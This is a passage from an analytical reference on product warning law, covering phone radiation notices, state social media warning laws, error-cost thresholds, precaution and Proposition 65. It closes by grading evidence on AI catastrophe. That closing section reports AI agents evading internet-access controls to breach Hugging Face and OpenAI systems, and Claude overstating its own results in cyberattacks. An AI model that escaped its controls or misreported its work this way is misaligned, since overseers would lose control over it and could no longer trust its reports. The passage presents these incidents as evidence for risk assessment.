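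Berkeley took a different approach in 2015 and based its notice on the FCC's own rules. The notice said that the federal government sets exposure guidelines, that someone who carries a connected phone in a pocket or bra may exceed them, and that the manual explains how to use the phone safely. It did not mention cancer. Manufacturers at the time usually tested phones a short distance from the body, and many manuals advised users to keep that distance, so anyone could check the main claim. The first version also said the potential risk was greater for children, which was harder to check. Judge Edward Chen blocked that sentence, and Berkeley deleted it. The Ninth Circuit declined to block the rest in 2017 and again in 2019, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of *NIFLA*.

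In 2020 Judge Chen nevertheless ruled that federal law preempted the notice. The FCC had told the court that the notice was misleading, because phones that meet federal rules are safe even against the body. According to the FCC, its limits are about 50 times below the level at which researchers have seen harm in laboratory animals, so a phone at twice the limit would still leave a margin of 25. Berkeley had accurately described a federal guideline, but a buyer who did not know about the safety margin could easily have mistaken a breach of the guideline for a danger.

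A year later, another federal court held that the FCC had not adequately explained why its 1996 limits protect people against harms other than cancer. As with glyphosate, the agency had failed to justify part of the opinion that had defeated a local warning.

### How strong is the evidence on social media?

In a 2023 advisory, Surgeon General Vivek Murthy wrote that social media may benefit some children but could pose "a profound risk of harm" to their mental health, as MediaPost's *Colorado Urges Court To Reinstate Social Media Warnings* reports. Without claiming that the science was settled, he argued in part that nobody had shown social media to be safe enough for children, which puts the burden of proof on the companies. In 2024 he called for mandatory warning labels, citing risks to children who spend two to three hours a day or more on social media, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota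 social media warning label law blocked*.

The advisory relied partly on a 2019 study by Kira Riehm and colleagues, who followed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15. Those who used social media for more than three hours a day had about twice the risk of later symptoms of anxiety and depression. The researchers adjusted for earlier mental health problems, but they could not measure every factor that could both increase a teenager's social media use and make her depressed, such as trouble at home.

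Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) were better able to separate cause from correlation because Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006. They compared students whose college had just gained access with students whose college was still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the median to about the 53rd percentile of poor mental health. This is good evidence of a causal effect, but it covers only college students and an early version of Facebook that few people used on their phones.

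Randomised experiments have found effects of similar size in adults. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) studied more than 35,000 users before the 2020 US election. People who gave up Facebook for six weeks reported an emotional state 0.06 standard deviations better than people who gave it up for one week, and the difference for Instagram was 0.04. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25. Such trials may underestimate the harm, because someone who quits alone loses touch with friends who are still online. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and could not distinguish the average effect from zero. His critics replied that he had mixed longer trials with ones lasting only days, in which people may miss their phones.

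The best-known evidence against a large effect comes from Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), who analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. If use and well-being both follow a bell curve, about 52 of every 100 heavier users would be in the unhappier half of all teenagers, compared with 48 of every 100 lighter users. But "digital technology" included television and computers. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues (2022) reanalysed such surveys and found considerably stronger associations for social media among girls, though these were still correlations.

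In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies found too little support in the research to conclude that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, though it accepted that some uses can harm some young people. This seems a fair reading. In IARC's terms, the evidence for adolescents would probably be "limited", since a causal link is credible but confounding could explain much of the association. The evidence may meet the FDA's "reasonable evidence" standard for a warning, at least about heavy use, but there is no "strong scientific consensus" of the kind the Ninth Circuit wanted for glyphosate.

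### Four state laws

Colorado, Minnesota, California and New York have nevertheless passed laws that require warnings. The table compares them.

| State | When the warning appears | Wording | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | After an hour's use in a day or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., then at least every 30 minutes, unless the company designs its own system | The company's own, with support from peer-reviewed articles or a state collection of research | Users under 18 |
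| Minnesota | At every visit, until the user leaves or acknowledges the potential for harm | Chosen by the state health department | Users of all ages |
| California | At the first visit each day, after three hours' use, and then hourly | Set by statute and attributed to the Surgeon General | Children and teenagers |
| New York | When a user first meets a feature such as an endless feed or autoplay, and periodically afterwards | Chosen by state officials | Users under 18 |

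Colorado's evidentiary threshold is unusually low because the law does not require the articles to agree or to establish a cause. It also lets companies choose among the articles. However, Colorado can seek up to $20,000 per violation, and each affected user counts as a separate violation, so a platform that failed to notify 1,000 children could owe $20 million.

FOX 9 quotes the warning that Minnesota's health department chose. The text identifies the state as its source, cites a link that "some studies have shown" between too much social media use and anxiety, depression and other problems, and ends with a crisis line number. This is literally true, since such studies exist. But according to NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the user must then acknowledge "the potential for harm" and choose to proceed "despite the risk". This step turns a cautious statement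 about correlations into an admission that the product is dangerous. The requirement also covers 70-year-olds, although most of the argument for labels concerns teenagers.

California's label links social media to serious mental health problems and adds that nobody has proved it safe for young people, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado Amid Challenge to Its Social* (2026). The second claim is also literally true, but so it would be for nearly any product that scientists had not studied thoroughly. A parent would probably take it to mean that something had gone wrong in the research so far.

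### Why a judge blocked Colorado's law

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Snap, sued Colorado over the law in August 2025. Judge William Martínez's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) blocked it on 6 November, eight weeks before it was due to take effect.

Colorado argued that the lenient Zauderer test applied because companies and their users have a commercial relationship. Martínez focused on the notice itself and reasoned that it would do far more than propose a sale, because it would make companies give an opinion on a matter of social, political and scientific concern. He also noted that the notice was not an advertisement, did not refer to a particular product and gave companies no economic benefit. He concluded that it was probably not commercial speech, so Colorado had to satisfy strict scrutiny, the test for laws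 that compel political or religious speech.

Martínez accepted that Colorado has a compelling interest in informing young people about excessive use. But under strict scrutiny a state must choose the means that restricts speech least, and he thought Colorado could inform minors itself or offer companies incentives to do so. The law already provided for a collection of research for schools. Colorado replied that a lesson at school is no substitute for a notice at the moment of use, but Martínez was not convinced that any difference between the two was large enough to matter.

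He gave little weight to companies' freedom to write their own text. In his view, every version would have to convey Colorado's belief that excessive use may be bad for young people, and the constitutional problem was that companies had to speak at all.

Martínez did not have to decide whether that belief was correct. Under his reasoning, Colorado's social media warning would probably fail even if every psychologist agreed with it. The glyphosate majority, by contrast, did not rule out a warning backed by a strong scientific consensus.

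The judge's test for commercial speech is hard to reconcile with ordinary product warnings. A cigarette warning is not an advertisement either, and no tobacco company profits from printing one. Weiser, Baumann and Towery (2026) make this point for Colorado in *Appellant's Reply Brief*, in the state's appeal to the Tenth Circuit. They argue that no product safety warning would count as commercial speech if it had to meet all three of the judge's criteria.

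Martínez had a better argument, based on the nature of the platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated choosing and arranging other people's posts as expression. Martínez compared a social media feed to a newspaper's editorial page. Weiser and colleagues answer that if a newspaper were printed on paper that catches fire in the sun, a state could surely require a fire warning on it without interfering with its journalism.

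The example works for harms that do not depend on what people read, and Colorado insists that its law concerns only the time they spend. Lost sleep fits that description, since a teenager who scrolls until 2 a.m. loses the same sleep whether she watches physics lectures or make-up tutorials. Any harm to body image, however, presumably depends on which pictures she sees, so a warning about it, as in Minnesota's text, comes closer to judging the content.

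### What Colorado now says a notice could contain

Weiser and colleagues offer a sample YouTube notice to show that a company could comply without taking sides. It asks whether the user would like a break and adds, "Research shows that sleep can improve mental and physical health." If the research on social media is equivocal, they say, a company may state that in its notice. In any enforcement case, the state would have to prove that the company's information lacked the required support. This is more favorable to companies than Proposition 65, which puts part of the burden of proof on them.

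Hardly anyone would dispute the sentence about sleep, but it is barely a warning. The statute calls for information that helps young users understand "the impact of social media on the developing brain", and the sample probably does not do that, since the sentence does not mention social media. Colorado also told the court in May 2026 that there was a "growing consensus" about the harm of excessive use. If companies are allowed to say that the evidence is equivocal, many children will see a notice that gives them little reason to stop scrolling.

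Colorado could also lose the case even if it wins the argument about commercial speech. Texas required pornographic websites to display warnings about addiction and damage to the developing brain. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit treated the warnings as commercial speech but blocked them because scientists disputed the claims. It held that a statement is uncontroversial only if there is no good-faith scientific dispute about its truth and it is not part of a live political or moral debate. A notice about sleep could meet that standard, but a notice that social media causes depression in teenagers would not at present.

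Purser and Middleton's *Brief for Amici Curiae State of Utah, 42 Other States* supports Colorado's appeal. According to Curley (2026), in *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law*, these states argue that the law is justified even under strict scrutiny. Colorado made that argument before Martínez but has dropped it on appeal. If the Tenth Circuit agrees with Martínez about the test, Colorado will have little to rely on, because appeals courts often ignore arguments that only outside supporters make.

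### The suits in Minnesota, California and New York

NetChoice sued Minnesota over the law in April 2026. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it from its planned start in July while the judge considered the case, so the warnings did not appear even though no court had blocked the law. Minnesota compares its notice to tobacco warnings, according to *Minn. Says Social Media Giants Are Emulating Big Tobacco* (Capriel, 2026). The comparison is stronger legally, since both notices concern a company's own product, than it is scientifically. Official bodies had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer before Congress required a cigarette warning, but no comparable body has concluded that social media causes depression.

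In October NetChoice asked a federal court in California to strike down that state's law (Grande, 2026, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). California's label relies on the Surgeon General's authority, but the Ninth Circuit has already held that attributing a disputed claim to IARC does not make it uncontroversial. The state could reply that in the glyphosate case most agencies disagreed with IARC, whereas the National Academies found the evidence on social media inconclusive and did not declare the platforms safe. That distinction may not be enough, because judges have tended to treat uncertainty as disagreement.

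NetChoice challenged New York's law in November and cited the Colorado injunction in support, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

States have had more success with laws that keep children off social media. In 2026 the Sixth Circuit restored an Ohio law that requires parental consent for users under 16 (CBS News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored*). That decision overturned the lower-court ruling that Martínez had cited. The Eleventh Circuit then let Florida enforce a ban on accounts for children under 14. It thought the ban probably did not depend on the content of speech, so Florida did not have to satisfy strict scrutiny (CBS News' *Appeals court lets Florida enforce social media ban for kids under 14*).

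Because of how the First Amendment treats compelled speech, a state may find it easier to bar a 13-year-old from social media than to require platforms to show her a warning. This is odd if one regards a warning as the milder measure.

### Making companies report their own policies

Some states require social media companies to disclose facts about themselves instead of opinions about harm. A 2024 New York law makes them publish their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. Each company must state whether its terms define categories such as hate speech and disinformation, what the definitions are, and how often it enforces them. The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation per day.

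X Corp., which owns the network formerly called Twitter, argued that these topics were too controversial for the Zauderer test. On 26 August 2026 Judge John Cronan disagreed and dismissed the case. According to Mondaq, he reasoned that a company's policies may be controversial, but that "the fact that they are what they are" is not. He relied on an earlier decision that let New York City require calorie counts on menus, which are factual even though restaurants choose what to cook.

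The Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion about a nearly identical California law in 2024. It held that a company that reports whether it defines hate speech also reveals whether it thinks hate speech should be defined and prohibited. It therefore treated the report as opinion rather than commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. Cronan has the better argument when a company has already published its rules, because copying them into a report adds no new opinion. The Ninth Circuit's worry is more reasonable for a company that has avoided such categories, since it may have to explain to the public why it has no rule on racism.

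Cronan's reasoning does not help defend health warnings. He distinguished New York's law from one that would require a company to state its opinions about its policies or its reasons for adopting them. A warning that social media harms children is more like an opinion, because nobody can confirm it by reading a company's documents.

Courts in the phone and social media cases have tended to favour statements that an outsider can check. Berkeley's description of a federal guideline passed the free speech test, but San Francisco's advice on avoiding radiation failed it. New York's policy reports survived, while Colorado's health notices are blocked. This is not a firm rule, since the Ninth Circuit rejected California's policy reports and preemption ended Berkeley's notice.

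A legislature could follow this pattern by requiring a platform to tell each teenager how long she has spent on it that day. The company's own records would settle any dispute about the number. Martínez might still object to compelling a platform to speak at all, but he would find it harder to call the notice an opinion. But a teenager who learns she has scrolled for four hours must work out for herself whether that is bad for her.

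Legislators could also require companies to publish any research they have done on how their products affect children. Readers could then learn something about harm, and companies would have to report only what they had found. But a company that must publish bad results has a reason not to look for them, and requiring AI developers to report their own safety tests could discourage testing in the same way. The law would therefore have to specify which studies companies must carry out, as pesticide law does.

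## Setting the level: the costs of false alarms and missed hazards

Warning laws set very different thresholds, and few justify the choice by the harm that false alarms and missed hazards would cause. A drafter could estimate that harm first, then use the estimates to work out how probable a hazard must be before a warning does more good than harm.

### A threshold from the costs of error

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real. Let F be the net cost of a warning if the hazard is not real, and M the net benefit of a warning if it is. F includes the price of new labels and whatever people lose by giving up a harmless product. M is the value of the illness and death that the warning prevents, minus what the warning costs. The expected gain from a warning is:

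p × M − (1 − p) × F

This is positive when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If F and M are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If M is nine times F, it is 10 per cent. The threshold depends only on the ratio of M to F, so a legislature can use the rule if it knows roughly how many times worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm.

Suppose a varnish contains a solvent that may damage the kidneys. If the solvent is harmless, a warning costs $0.2 million a year, mostly because some buyers switch to a dearer brand. If it is harmful, the warning has a net benefit of $1.8 million a year. The threshold is:

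0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8) = 10 per cent

Now suppose that a common painkiller may harm the fetus. If it does not, a warning still leads some pregnant women to leave a fever untreated, at a cost of $9 million a year. If it does, the warning has a net benefit of $6 million. The threshold is:

9 ÷ (9 + 6) = 60 per cent

A law with a single threshold for both products will require warnings too late for the varnish or too early for the painkiller. IARC's grades do not stand for probabilities, so the drafter would also have to decide which grade means a hazard is at least 10 per cent likely.

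### Waiting for a decisive study

An agency can also wait for better evidence. Suppose the varnish will be on sale for 20 years, and a study due in two years will settle whether the solvent is dangerous. If the agency waits and the hazard is real, it loses two years of benefit, or 2 × $1.8 million = $3.6 million.

The cost of an immediate false alarm depends on whether the agency can withdraw the warning. If it removes the label as soon as the study shows the solvent is harmless, a false alarm costs $0.4 million (2 years × $0.2 million a year). The threshold is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 3.6), which is still 10 per cent, so the pending study is no reason to delay the warning. If the label stays for all 20 years, a false alarm costs $4 million and the threshold rises to 4 ÷ (4 + 3.6), or 53 per cent.

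Waiting is therefore attractive mainly when a warning is hard to undo. The saccharin label lasted more than twenty years, which suggests that warnings often are. But waiting is expensive if the study is slow, and cancer studies can easily take 15 years. Over that time, the agency would lose 15 × $1.8 million = $27 million of benefit if the hazard was real, which would lower the threshold for a permanent label to 13 per cent.

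### Counting only the harm that the warning prevents

People can easily exaggerate M by counting all the harm a hazard would do instead of only the harm a label would prevent. Suppose a hazard, if real, causes 500 cancers a year, each cancer costs society $1 million, and F is $5 million. Counting every cancer puts M at $500 million and the threshold at about 1 per cent. But if the label prevents only 2 per cent of the cancers, M is at most $10 million and the threshold is at least 33 per cent.

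The same caution applies to the history of missed hazards. Asbestos causes a cancer of the lining of the lungs, a link that was plausible but unproven in 1965. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in that year, instead of in 1993, would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims and €19 billion. A warning label would have achieved only part of this, because many of the people who breathed the dust would never have seen the label.

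If M has no upper limit, the formula stops being useful. With F at $5 million, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent when M is $5 billion and about one in a million when M is $5 trillion. If M is infinite, the threshold is zero, and the law must require a warning about any danger that someone can describe. This is true even if the warning would avert only a small share of the harm, because a small share of infinity is still infinite. The conclusion is also unstable, since a warning might conceivably make a catastrophe more likely, which would count as an infinite cost. A drafter worried about catastrophes, including those that AI might cause, has to put some finite value on them and estimate how far a label would change the odds.

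### Whether scientists can leave the costs to others

The formula suggests that scientists should estimate p and politicians should estimate F and M. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can estimate p without also estimating F and M.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists must make value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

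Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept hypotheses and can instead report probabilities for other people to act on. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might be meant for children or for animals. No single standard of proof suits both uses, so a scientist who simply declared the batch safe would serve at least one set of users badly. Rudner had anticipated this answer and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Jeffrey thought this was a mistake, because a person can be 70 per cent confident of something without also deciding to accept that they are.

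Jeffrey seems right about the last step, and his reply counts against laws that rely on IARC's grades. A panel that finds the evidence "sufficient" has accepted a hypothesis without knowing whether its finding will be used to put a warning on a varnish or a painkiller.

But Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists make similar decisions long before they could report a probability. One of her examples was a 1978 experiment in which rats ate dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Three sets of pathologists examined slides of the same rats' livers, in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and disagreed about how many showed tumours. The 1990 group, which the paper industry had sponsored, found the fewest. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist has more reason to count those as tumours if she fears a missed hazard more than a false alarm. Her choice will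 affect every later estimate of p, but a legislator who reads only the final figure cannot tell which error she tried to avoid. The disputed kidney tumour in the glyphosate research raises the same difficulty.

Scientists can reduce the problem by reporting how the probability changes if they classify the borderline slides the other way. A range of 5 to 20 per cent is less convenient than a single figure, but it shows the legislature how much the estimate depends on the pathologist's judgement.

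### The dispute over precaution

Supporters of the precautionary principle often doubt that anyone can estimate p for a new hazard, and would rather err on the side of safety. The weak form of the principle is only that lack of certainty is no reason to postpone protection. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts this but considers it close to a truism. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues against a stronger form, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible health risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

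Sunstein objects that the strong principle forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. The principle requires a warning if the painkiller might harm the fetus, but it also forbids that warning if it might lead to untreated fevers that harm the fetus. He argues that people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, usually the new or vivid ones. Governments' records are at least consistent with his view. *Application of the Precautionary Principle* describes how Wiener and colleagues compared EU and US regulation of 100 risks and found that both were selective about precaution and neither was consistently more cautious.

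Daniel Steel defends the precautionary principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring precautions to be proportional, which means both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the least costly of the consistent precautions.

A rule might require a label whenever there is a credible mechanism by which a product could cause serious disease. The same test can be applied to the label itself. A varnish label passes because nobody has a credible account of how it could cause serious disease. A painkiller label fails because it could lead people to leave a fever untreated, which might cause serious disease. The drafter then has to look for a milder measure, such as advice to take the lowest effective dose, or raise the standard of evidence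 until only one of the two dangers, the painkiller or the untreated fever, meets it.

This answers Sunstein's charge that precaution always contradicts itself. Regulators must still compare harms, since someone has to decide what counts as "serious" and "credible", and a small change in either definition can reverse the result. Steel's approach is most useful where the formula gives no answer. If experts put the probability that the solvent is harmful anywhere between 1 and 30 per cent, a threshold of 10 per cent does not settle whether to warn, but Steel's rule does if the mechanism is credible and the label is cheap.

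### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often say that low thresholds produce many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, which builds on a 2007 article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had called over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more), that the risk did not exist.

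The table shows how the 88 cases in their list divide.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody had regulated the supposed risk | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
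| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a 1976 campaign to vaccinate Americans against swine flu, restrictions on irradiating food to kill bacteria, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Only the saccharin case centred on a compulsory warning.

The 4 false alarms among the 88 cases do not show how often precautionary rules are mistaken, because the cases came from critics' lists and not from a random sample of regulations. A mistaken rule that nobody complained about would not appear. The standard for calling a case a false alarm is also very hard to meet, because scientists can seldom establish that something is harmless. If all 32 uncertain cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 per cent of the 88 cases.

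The two researchers admit that sorting the cases took judgement and that others might sort them differently, but they published the whole list for readers to check. They are less careful when they conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards, because they did not count missed hazards in the same way. They suggest that one reason for the low number of false alarms is that regulators have concentrated on avoiding them. If so, the record shows what happens under high thresholds, and lower ones would produce more false alarms, which weakens the researchers' case for more precaution.

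Their review is more informative about consequences. They argue that the saccharin and irradiation cases did fairly little damage because people had alternatives, such as other sweeteners or better hygiene in food factories. They also say regulators can catch over-regulation quickly, but the saccharin label is a poor example of that.

Swine flu was much more expensive. In early 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918–1919. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The last flu pandemic, in 1968, had cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the campaign was worth its price when the probability of a pandemic exceeded:

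135 ÷ 1,950 = 7 per cent

The earlier formula is enough here, since the government would spend the $135 million either way and F + M is the loss prevented. By that threshold, Ford's decision looks defensible, and Hansen and Tickner also decline to call it an overreaction.

The pandemic did not occur. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. Lawsuits roughly doubled the federal bill, and states and cities spent another $24 million. At the final cost of about $224 million, the threshold would have been 11 per cent, even without counting the deaths separately.

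One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Stockpiling would have avoided the nerve disease and most of the lawsuits. Some colleagues thought it would take too long to distribute the doses once people were falling ill, and in the 1957 pandemic most of the vaccine had arrived too late. Waiting for a clearer sign works only if it comes well before the harm.

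### How people read warnings, and whether they stop reading

Both F and M depend on the response to a warning. People may overreact to a small risk or ignore the label.

In *Product Risk Labeling*, the economist Viscusi worries that people will overreact to warnings. He argues that a warning puts a product in the same class as cigarettes and hazardous household chemicals, however small its risk. In a 1988 article on food cancer warnings, which the Mackinac Center quotes, he feared that the warnings would "unduly alarm" people instead of informing them.

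In an experiment, Peter Wiedemann and colleagues (2014) tested how people understood IARC's announcement that radiation from phones is "possibly carcinogenic". Many misread both that phrase and the figure for the increase in risk. People can also overreact to a real hazard. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2010) studied American households after the government advised pregnant women and young children to avoid fish high in mercury. Households at risk cut back on all fish instead of switching to safer species, so they also lost beneficial fats.

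The opposite worry is that too many warnings will teach people to ignore them. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2016), in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, compare the American system to a guard who shouts the same thing whether he has seen a wolf or a puppy. People meet far more puppies, so they stop listening. The Los Angeles Times' *Warning* (2016) applies the argument to Proposition 65, whose signs appear almost everywhere without making clear whether there is any real danger. Robinson and colleagues point out that a 1927 American law on caustic poisons required warnings for only a dozen of the most toxic chemicals. Proposition 65 now covers about 900, and businesses often warn needlessly to avoid lawsuits.

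Dilution would add a harm that is easy to leave out of F, because nobody will trace the resulting deaths to a particular trivial warning. Suppose that a set of serious warnings prevents 1,000 deaths a year, and that each new trivial warning makes people 0.1 per cent less likely to heed them. Each trivial warning then leads to one more death a year.

Most evidence that repeated or mistaken warnings become less effective comes from outside consumer products. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a computer reminder for each additional one they received in a visit. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of recent tornado warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths.

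These findings make dilution plausible for cancer warnings, but they do not measure it. People learn within an hour or so that a tornado warning was false, but a shopper never finds out whether the chemical in her handbag was harmless. Doctors are also often right to dismiss reminders. Robinson and colleagues illustrate their argument with cigarettes, mercury in seafood, trans fats and Proposition 65, but these examples cannot show how much each extra label reduces people's attention to warnings.

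The warnings Robinson and colleagues propose would be useful even if dilution turned out to be small. They would give people a roughly accurate idea of their risk, or at least let them tell serious risks from mild ones. The EU's two cancer phrases do neither, because they differ only in the strength of the evidence they indicate.

### What Proposition 65 did to products and people

A warning that nobody reads can still prevent harm if companies change their products to avoid giving it. Two recent studies looked for this effect in California.

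*Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) examined 37 chemicals between 1999 and 2016, using a federal survey that tests the blood and urine of about 5,000 people a year. California had listed 11 of the chemicals before the survey began, and it listed another 11 during the survey and four afterwards. It never listed the remaining 11, which were close relatives of listed chemicals.

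For the 11 chemicals listed during the survey, the researchers compared the change in levels in Californians' bodies with the change in other Americans' bodies. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affects both groups equally. Suppose the average level of a chemical falls by 4 units in California and by 2 units elsewhere. The law's estimated effect in California is the difference, a reduction of 2 units.

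The study found no statistically significant difference between Californians and other Americans in how average levels of any of the 11 chemicals changed after listing. One of them is BPA, which manufacturers use in plastic bottles and the linings of food cans. After California listed it in 2013, levels were about a third lower than before among Californians and about 40 per cent lower among other Americans, a gap that chance could easily explain.

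This result could mean that the law had no effect, or that it changed products nationwide, since few companies want to make a separate version for California. In the second case, other Americans also benefited, so they can't serve as a comparison group. Knox and colleagues favour the second explanation for several chemicals. They have good grounds for one of them, DEHP, which makes plastics flexible. After California listed it as a reproductive hazard in 2003, companies settled lawsuits by agreeing to remove it.

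The national trends are weaker evidence. Levels fell after listing for 6 of the 11 chemicals that California listed during the survey, but they also fell for 11 of the 15 it had not listed by 2016. PFOA, the chemical from non-stick coatings, fell by 62 per cent before California listed it in 2017, partly because the EPA had negotiated a voluntary phase-out with manufacturers. Publicity, lawsuits and other regulation affected many of these chemicals at once.

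Pairs of related chemicals offer a better clue. The typical level of BPA fell by 15 per cent between the 2013–2014 and 2015–2016 surveys, while that of BPS, an unlisted substitute, rose by 20 per cent. As DEHP declined, a related chemical, DiNP, increased. California listed DiNP in 2013, and its level then fell by 65 per cent between the same two surveys. General concern about plastics would not easily explain why companies moved from a listed chemical to an unlisted one, then moved away from that one too after it was listed. However, these percentages each compare only two rounds of the survey.

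The data are also limited because the survey covers only 15 places a year and is not designed to represent individual states. It tests for only a small fraction of the chemicals on California's list, mostly ones that had already caused concern. Silent Spring Institute's *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* discloses that part of the funding came from payments that private litigants had directed to the institute in Proposition 65 cases. This is a reason for caution, although the researchers reported their null result plainly.

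For the second study, Jennifer Ohayon and colleagues conducted 32 interviews with large manufacturers and retailers, according to Food Packaging Forum's *California’s Proposition 65 influences industry decision making, research shows*. Scientific American reports that companies commonly replaced ingredients that would have required a warning, in part to avoid litigation. This supports the view that the law affects products nationally, because the people interviewed knew why their companies had acted. But 32 interviews cannot show how common the practice is, and smaller firms may respond differently. The companies were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their accounts against their products.

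California overstates the findings of this research. OEHHA's *Informing Californians’ Choices and Reducing Chemical Exposures* says the studies "confirm" the law's positive impact. It also quotes Knox and colleagues as finding that the law "prompted" manufacturers to drop certain chemicals, although they wrote that it "appears to have" done so.

If companies do respond in this way, M is larger than studies of shoppers suggest, because reformulation protects people who never look at a label. But if the replacement is also harmful, reformulation protects them less than the fall in the listed chemical implies. When the original hazard is not real, a company may replace a harmless ingredient with one that nobody has tested properly, which adds to F.

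Knox and colleagues suggest regulating groups of closely related chemicals together, or requiring companies to choose safer alternatives. Listing a group would have stopped companies from escaping the BPA warning by switching to BPS. It would also require warnings about some chemicals solely because they resemble a known hazard, so a legislature that listed groups would lower its evidentiary threshold for every untested member.

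## Grading the evidence on AI catastrophe

The cost formula gives the probability a hazard must reach before a warning does more good than harm, but experts disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research for governments but does not grade it as IARC grades evidence on cancer. No official panel has graded the evidence on AI this way, so the grades below are this reference's own, and another assessor could reasonably choose different ones.

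AI catastrophe is too broad to grade as one hazard. AI systems might carry out or assist a cyberattack that kills many people or does comparable damage. They might help someone make a biological weapon. They might irreversibly escape human control. Any of these, or something nobody has thought of, might end in human extinction.

For AI, the nearest equivalents to IARC's human, animal and mechanistic evidence are real incidents, controlled tests, and arguments about how the harm would occur. Incident evidence is sufficient if AI has already caused harm on the scale in question, and limited if smaller events make harm on that scale credible. Test evidence is sufficient if independent testers have seen AI systems perform the main steps, and limited if the results conflict or the conditions were very artificial. An argument about mechanism is strong if observations support each step. IARC's table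 then combines these ratings into an overall grade of known, probable, possible or not classifiable.

### Large cyberattacks

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that act on computers with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* cites a review by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

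In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but only a few of the attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes overstated what it had achieved.

These incidents establish that AI systems can break into real organisations without a person directing every step. Neither came close to killing anyone or causing damage on a national scale, so they are limited evidence about large attacks.

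The best controlled tests come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It reported in December 2025 that AI models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, which made the attack easier than it would be at a bank or a power company. The evidence still seems sufficient, because the Hugging Face breach showed that similar skills work against real defences.

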